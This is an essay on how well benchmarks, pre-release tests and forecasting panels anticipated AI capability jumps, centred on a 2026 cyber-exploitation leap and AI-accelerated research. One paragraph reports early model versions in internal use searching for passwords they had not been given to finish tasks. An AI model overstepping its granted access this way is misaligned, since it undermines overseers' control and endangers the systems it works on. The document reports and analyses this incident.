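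The people who did see the data seem to have learned a lot from it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic knew about the acceleration earlier. In its public risk report that August, it described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

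The difference matters because Anthropic's current policy, as Cotra describes it, counts progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate as a dramatic acceleration if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months late.

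## Tests before release and the cyber jump of 2026

The trend lines discussed so far are based mostly on released models. Developers and a few outside testers see models before release, and some of them have measured cyber attack skill since 2023, so they should have been well placed to notice the jump of April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, largely because it was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks.

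### Google's alert in 2025

Google gave the clearest early warning, in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. Google sets an alert level well below each danger threshold in its policy. If a model stays below the alert level, Google's models are supposed to be unlikely to reach the threshold before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the alert level for one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if its help cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold.

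Google's older tests would have given little sign of this improvement. In versions tested up to June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy capture-the-flag challenges and 11 of 13 medium ones, which left almost no room for improvement. It solved only one of 13 hard challenges, which were too difficult to show much progress. The improvement was visible on a newer set of 48 challenges, based on the skills that real attackers need. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the 12 hard challenges in that set, which Google designed for the level of an experienced professional.

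On the newer set, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on average only once in 20 attempts would meet that standard 79% to 92% of the time. This is a sensible rule for an early warning because it detects an ability while it is still unreliable.

Google planned extra tests because it thought it possible that revisions in the next few months would produce a model that reached the threshold. No model did so in the extra tests it reported. We can't score this warning because "possible" could mean 10% or 50%. The warning was also about Google's own models, and the jump came from another company about ten months later. Google was right about the direction, but its report didn't contain enough information to predict the size or date of the jump.

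### The tests ran out first

OpenAI took a broader precaution. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk and was strengthening its models for defensive cyber work. This was four months before the Mythos announcement and may well have led to useful preparation. But the assumption was a weak forecast because it applied to every new model and so couldn't identify which one would bring a jump in cyber capability.

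Anthropic came closer in early February 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench when given 30 attempts at each exercise. It scored 66% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description. Anthropic considered all its cyber evaluations saturated and concluded that it could no longer use them to track progress. This was premature for CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview later scored 83%, but correct for Cybench. Both models succeeded on every attempt at a set of 35 Cybench exercises, so a forecaster who watched only Cybench would have seen no jump.

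Anthropic's testers had also seen signs in Opus 4.6 of abilities they had expected to appear later. This is the best evidence that somebody at the company had reason to expect a jump, since a developer whose model is ahead of expectations should expect the next one to be stronger too. But the card does not specify when Anthropic had expected those abilities or what it expected next, and it reports that Opus 4.6 still failed many of the hardest tasks.

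Anthropic's policy had formal thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research but none for cyber attacks, so no cyber test result could trigger a required safeguard. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do, and later noted that its policy had not required this.

### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the most useful trend data. In its cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and takes from expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results from different years are comparable.

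AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of these horizons at eight months in November 2025, and at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, in February 2026. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI therefore had good evidence before the Mythos announcement that cyber skill was growing faster than it had thought a few months earlier.

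Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above both trends. AISI puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Mythos Preview, released about six months later, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or roughly 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time on these tasks, which would make the gap look larger than it was, but even going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or 14 months at the February rate.

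A perfect score on six tasks is weak evidence that the model's 80% horizon is beyond eight hours, because a model that could solve 80% of all eight-hour cyber tasks would solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how far beyond eight hours the horizon might be. AISI also had few human timings for these long tasks. It did not offer its curve as a prediction, and it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

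### Simulated attacks on whole networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many linked steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a network that controls industrial equipment.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, covers an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. This checkpoint was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

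In May AISI reported that a later checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. These results came only a month after the model's launch (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because if the two checkpoints were equally good, the later one would still do this much better about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

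Completion rates make the change look more sudden than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones but never finished, and the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22. As with exact-match scoring, small gains on each step can produce a large gain in the completion rate. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise its completion rate from 30% to 60%. Forecasters who followed the average number of steps would have had some warning that a first completion was near, even while the completion rate was still zero.

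In May AISI said it was developing tougher ranges. By 1 December two models had solved the hardest one it had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that this range contained no planted flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, called for a response in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

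### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

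On the old trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. A developer with a safety buffer equal to six months of progress at the usual rate would have used it up in a single release.

Nobody could have measured the seven-month error in April, because Epoch AI published the index in June and two of the tests that contribute most to the jump did not exist when Anthropic announced the model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a technical post from Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that no public benchmark for developing exploits (working methods of taking advantage of a flaw) was hard enough at the time. Academic researchers then released two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

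| Test | In use by 7 April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 exercises | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | Yes | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Yes | 16 | 22 |
| ExploitGym, exploits for 898 known flaws | No | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits for 41 known flaws | No | 0 | 21 |

The CyberGym score for Opus 4.6 is one point higher here than in its own system card because of rounding. Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74%, which would make the gap on that test smaller still. The figures for The Last Ones come from the early Mythos checkpoint.

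The jump looks small or invisible on the older tests and about tenfold or more on the newer ones. Researchers developed the newer tests while Mythos Preview was the strongest model, so these tests may exaggerate its lead somewhat. But the older tests measured mainly whether a model could find or trigger a flaw, while the newer ones measure whether it can turn that flaw into an attack, the ability that worried Anthropic. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on both new benchmarks, and ExploitBench's developers checked the results on theirs.

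One measure suggests progress had sped up before Mythos Preview. In SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own benchmark, models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. According to Cheng and colleagues, the amount stolen doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months for models since. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so anyone watching this measure might have noticed the change a few months early. However, the latest version of the test has only 12 contracts, so one or two valuable ones can change the total a lot.

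### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a disaster. According to Epoch AI, many of these comparisons used either the early Mythos checkpoint, which really was close to GPT-5.5, or benchmarks that were nearly saturated.

The stronger objections are about finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them repair their software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more, or 3.6 times as many, in May. The increase may not be due to the new model, because Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits. If organizations had searched 3.6 times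 as hard with older models, they might have found just as many flaws.

Curl, a widely used code library for transferring data, was a harder test because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic publicized. This is weaker evidence than the curl result, because recognizing a flaw that somebody else has found is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

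Epoch AI accepts much of this. It concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at this on a fixed budget. The model seems to raise fewer false alarms and to judge better which flaws are serious, which saves human reviewers time. Its large advance was in developing exploits. Curl's result provides little evidence about that ability, because the maintainers were looking for flaws, not developing exploits.

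The evidence for a jump is good for exploit development but weak for finding flaws, for which Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark. Giving old and new models the same unexamined code and the same budget could settle the rest of the dispute. Forecasters who had asked about "cyber skill" in general would have had trouble agreeing on whether the jump happened.

### What Anthropic expected

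Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would have very strong general abilities. These signs worried the company enough that it spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had done so. By contrast, the *System Card* describes the "striking leap" in cyber skill as something Anthropic found in testing.

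According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the model's cyber skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer in this position can expect cyber skill to improve along with the model's other skills, but has no training target from which to predict how much.

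There was little to extrapolate from before the jump, as one earlier test shows. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to find and repair flaws in it. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into exploits, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the task into a formal evaluation with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Opus 4.6's two successes would have been enough to show that the ability existed, and a method like PassUntil, which measures tiny success rates, could have used them to start a trend line, but one model's success rate provides only one point.

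Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, so the high success rate partly reflected two easy targets. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In all, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. This is a clear improvement, but the success rates alone made it look larger.

Anthropic's version of the ECI also showed progress speeding up. The company fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the break. The range is wide because each line is fitted to only a few models. When the break is at the model just before Mythos Preview, the second line has only two points. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks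 in the index were too easy for it.

Anthropic recalculated the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. This is the right check because a forecaster would have had only that data. The company concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, although with large error bars. But it introduced the index with this model, so it had no earlier forecast from the index to compare with the result. The index also covers general ability, not just cyber skill.

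Anthropic attributes the bend to particular advances by its human researchers, made without much help from AI, but has not published the details. If this is right, people who knew about those advances had better reason to expect a jump than people who had only the test scores. The same was true of reasoning models, where knowing the idea behind the method was more informative than knowing the scores of earlier models.

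Some of the model's behaviour also surprised Anthropic after the 24-hour check. In internal use, early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, such as searching for passwords they had not been given. The model's skill made this behaviour more dangerous. Anthropic says it did not know how serious the risk was when it first allowed internal use. Its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers, where these incidents happened.

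### Why test scores are lower bounds

AISI's results show how much a score depends on the conditions of the test. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and all six on every attempt without it. AISI keeps the limit because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

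AISI found that recent models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit understates the newest models' horizons most. Lowering every horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time, but this uneven effect means that the true doubling time is probably shorter than the measured one. A forecaster who used AISI's trend would have started from too low a horizon and projected too slow a growth rate.

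Weak tools have a similar effect. With ExploitBench's standard tools, only Mythos Preview produced a full exploit, but another model did so for two of the 41 flaws when its developer used its own tools. ExploitGym's two-hour limit may have cut off some attempts that would have succeeded. Grading errors can also hide ability. Anthropic found that its Cybench grader had marked some correct answers wrong.

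Tests before release can underestimate a model because developers often give outside testers an unfinished version to allow time for testing. The outside tests in Anthropic's system card used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. Anthropic treated that failure as evidence that the improvement was limited. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the range. If the model that partners were already using was as strong as the newer checkpoint, anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated it.

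A run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't finish a cyber range. A model with a 26% chance of finishing on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about one time in 20.

The scores are lower bounds only on what a model can do in the test itself, and they can overestimate the damage it would do outside the test. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks may be much harder to attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* interprets AISI's first results as showing that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks on its own, but AISI had not tested such networks and could not say either way.

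### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, in separate tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and were there from the start. They do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography). The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

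Unlike a set of exercises, which measures only the model, these tests also uncovered weaknesses in systems that people rely on, so the companies had to decide whom to tell. They first told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned, without giving details, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Anthropic had published research on a different kind of cryptography two days earlier, and it was unclear whether the warning referred to that. The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate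 from Anthropic's research. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses.

Here, testing gave defenders a warning before the companies released the models, as supporters of such tests had hoped. We can't measure how much time the warning gave them, because the dates are secret. We also don't know how surprised the companies were, because they haven't said whether they expected the discovery.

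The time left to act is also uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems in the UK should move by the end of 2030. The two companies reached these findings separately within a few months, so others could plausibly follow. If another developer's models find the same weaknesses in mid-2027, Anthropic and OpenAI will have had enough warning, but an organization working to the 2030 deadline will not.

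### Who found out, and when

| Who | Mythos Preview's cyber skill | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' researchers | Testing before 7 April 2026; internal use began on 24 February | "Recent months" before December 2026 |
| Governments | Before 7 April, through tests before release | The US promptly after the discovery; the UK by 3 December |
| The public | 7 April | 2 December; the companies' names on 5 December |

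By the strict standard, a prediction of the cyber jump had to come before 24 February, when the first early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic. Google's alert came about eight months before that date, and the system card for Opus 4.6 came 19 days before it. AISI's estimate of eight months per doubling was also early enough. All three pointed to rising cyber skill, but none gave a probability or a date for a jump, and AISI's estimate, the only one with numbers, predicted much slower progress. AISI's better estimate of 4.7 months also dates from February, but it remained internal until a post on 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic had announced the model.

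Detection before release went much better. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's new cyber skill within six weeks of starting to use the model internally, early enough to change its plans for the model, and outside testers confirmed much of it. The public learned of the skill while access was still restricted, whereas in the virology case the public could use a model with expert-level skill more than a year before anyone published the test result.

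The time this gave defenders depends on when other models caught up. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to 12 months. The early checkpoint that AISI described in April had a much shorter lead. By 13 May, AISI had tested GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as that checkpoint had.

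## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

None of the warnings about cyber attack skill came with a probability, but participants in forecasting tournaments and expert panels must give numerical predictions before the outcome is known. They can also look up published benchmark scores, so their record gives an idea of how much attentive people can foresee with the help of evaluation results.

### The first contest on MATH and MMLU

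In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Two of its questions were about the best scores AI models would reach by the end of June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students. The figures in the table come from *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post that Cotra drafted with Kelsey Piper.

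| Benchmark | Score when the benchmark came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

Entrants in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting contest thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022. They forecast 52% by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt because he had expected even slower progress. A model reached 50% in mid-2022.

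The size of the MATH error depended on the exact deadline. The paper on Minerva, the model that scored 50%, came out on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline two days earlier, the forecast of 13% would have been too high, and the question would have counted as an overestimate of AI progress. Hypermind's software also limited how widely entrants could spread their probabilities on some questions, which made it harder to allow for a surprising result.

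"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better methods as well as larger models. This was a reasonable reading of the scores, but they gave no indication of when better methods would arrive.

Steinhardt's forecasts were much better the following year. In mid-2022 he registered probability distributions for mid-2023 performance on both benchmarks, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. Sarma and colleagues conclude that by the second year machine-learning researchers in general had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress on benchmarks.

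### Metaculus and the opposite errors

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single prediction. In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI on the site, with prizes for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

The combined forecasts had an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the range of possible answers would score zero, and about 70% of the AI forecasts did better than that. The forecasters therefore knew something about AI progress, but less than Metaculus users usually know about the subjects they forecast.

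Prieto found no overall bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but that could have been chance. Some of these other measures have little to do with AI capability. For example, several questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. So the evidence supports only the claim that forecasters were too cautious about benchmark scores.

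The Minerva accident does not seem typical. Prieto looked through the ten largest errors and thought none came from a paper published just before the deadline.

Some Metaculus forecasts look much better than they are. Barnett (2021) asked forecasters to predict the best score on MATH before 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 95% and the answer was 94.8%. But the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, when the scores were already public, so the final forecast was an estimate of existing results rather than a prediction of future ones.

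### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

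Four of the outcomes were test results: the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long passages), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened and the corresponding surprisal.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprisal (bits) | Domain experts | Surprisal (bits) |
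|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Average | | 3.7 | | 2.2 |

The figures for the three benchmarks depend on how wide a range of scores counts as "the outcome". Suppose a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over scores from 70% to 90%, and the result is 84%. If the outcome is a five-point range around the result, the forecaster gave it a 25% probability, for a surprisal of 2 bits. If it is a one-point range, they gave it 5%, for 4.3 bits. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not give the ranges, so the averages of 3.7 and 2.2 bits are only rough measures of how surprised people should have been. The gap between the groups is more informative, provided the ranges were the same for both. A gap of 1.5 bits means the experts typically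 gave the outcomes almost three times the probability that the superforecasters did.

Experts may simply tend to expect the technology they work on to advance quickly, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate even if they didn't understand AI better than superforecasters did. The same tendency could explain why climate experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and further from the truth. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the result was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

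Neither group's individual forecasters beat trend extrapolation across the 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores were changing quickly, so we can't infer from the overall result whether trend extrapolation would have beaten the forecasters on the four AI questions.

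Participants also expected little growth in spending. Both groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence, by contrast, predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters can't learn how much a developer will spend on its next model by testing an existing one.

### A survey about 2025

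The forecasts for 2025 were considerably better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. For three of the benchmarks, the trend forecast that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 is a natural baseline.

| Benchmark | Starting score in the survey | Median forecast | Trend forecast | Result |
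|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | None | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | None | 40.7% |

OSWorld consists of everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result are not fully comparable. The RE-Bench result covers only five of RE-Bench's seven tasks.

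The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, about seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. A forecast of no change would have been far worse on all five. But on the benchmarks where we can compare them, the respondents did little better than the trend line overall. They were one point further off on SWE-bench Verified and four points further off on Cybench. They were much closer on RE-Bench, although the trend forecast there was for a simple agent.

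The respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Between 127 and 149 people per benchmark gave an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of intervals that contained the result averaged 81%, close to the ideal 80%, and ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. But the five results came from similar models in a single year, so the respondents could easily have looked much better or worse in another year.

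### A Cybench score the forecasters didn't have

The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, achieved by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the organisers did not know the US government's AI Safety Institute had found that o1 scored 45%.

Leaving out the 45% score probably made the forecasts less accurate. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. If respondents had expected the same gain from 45%, their median would have been 72%, halving the error. The missing score also came from a reasoning model, so it was a sign that the new training method improved hacking skill.

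The wrong starting score can't explain the whole error. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents wrote down. Some had not extrapolated and just noted that the exercises were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would draw scrutiny.

An outdated figure affected the survey's question about revenue too. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents had seen a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion, because the one they saw used an August number for OpenAI. Applying their growth rate to the better figure gives about $22 billion, which removes 40% of the error. Most of the remaining error came from faster growth than respondents expected. Their 80%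 intervals contained the result only 58% of the time, much less often than on the benchmarks.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The organisers also asked respondents to forecast the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Under its 2023 safety policy, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas, and respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

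| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.7 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.6 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 1.7 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The respondents' average surprisal on the three questions with an answer is 1.03 bits. Answering 50% to every question would have given an average of exactly one bit, so the respondents did no better than chance on this small sample.

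The weapons question accounts for most of the surprise, and without it the average falls to 0.68 bits. Its answer is debatable because OpenAI replaced the policy in April 2025. AI Digest expected at the time to record the question as ambiguous, but Epoch AI counts it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of high risk.

These questions are harder to learn from than benchmark scores, because a rating depends on the company's judgement as well as the model's ability. A respondent could correctly predict what models would be able to do and still be wrong about how OpenAI would classify them.

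### A monthly panel of experts

Most respondents to the AI Digest survey came through the organisers' newsletter and social media, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a panel that policymakers would recognize as expert. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 people, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

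The surveys began in June 2025 and run monthly. On most numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. They also explain their reasoning, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the organisers can see who was accurate and how views change. This is close to the recommendation by Sarma and colleagues to hold frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and record each forecaster's accuracy.

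In the first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average, so having too many people from one field doesn't easily explain the panel's errors.

Experts underestimated how quickly scores would rise on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast five years early.

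The error is real but less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%, so the experts may have underestimated the models' ability by much less than the score suggests. (The score at the end of 2025 is itself in dispute, because Todd, a panelist, puts it at 53%.)

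The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon looked too low even sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's forecast and about 90% of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

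The experts' forecast almost exactly matches METR's slowest trend, a doubling time of 196 days. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, that trend takes it from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.7 hours at the end of the year. A doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, gives 5.8 hours.

The score in the question was also out of date, as with Cybench, because the best model was already well ahead of it. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published its measurement of the model.

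The panelists' longer forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would have an 80% horizon of at least eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Even if the horizon doubled every 196 days from the Mythos measurement, it would reach eight hours around the beginning of 2027.

A wrong starting figure can also hide too much optimism about growth, as in the panel's question about AI at work. Panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024. A later version of the same study gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The forecast was too low, but it was double the figure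 panelists had seen, and the increase from 4.1% to 5.7% is only about 40%. If panelists had started from 4.1% and still expected a doubling, their forecast would have been 8.2%, which is too high.

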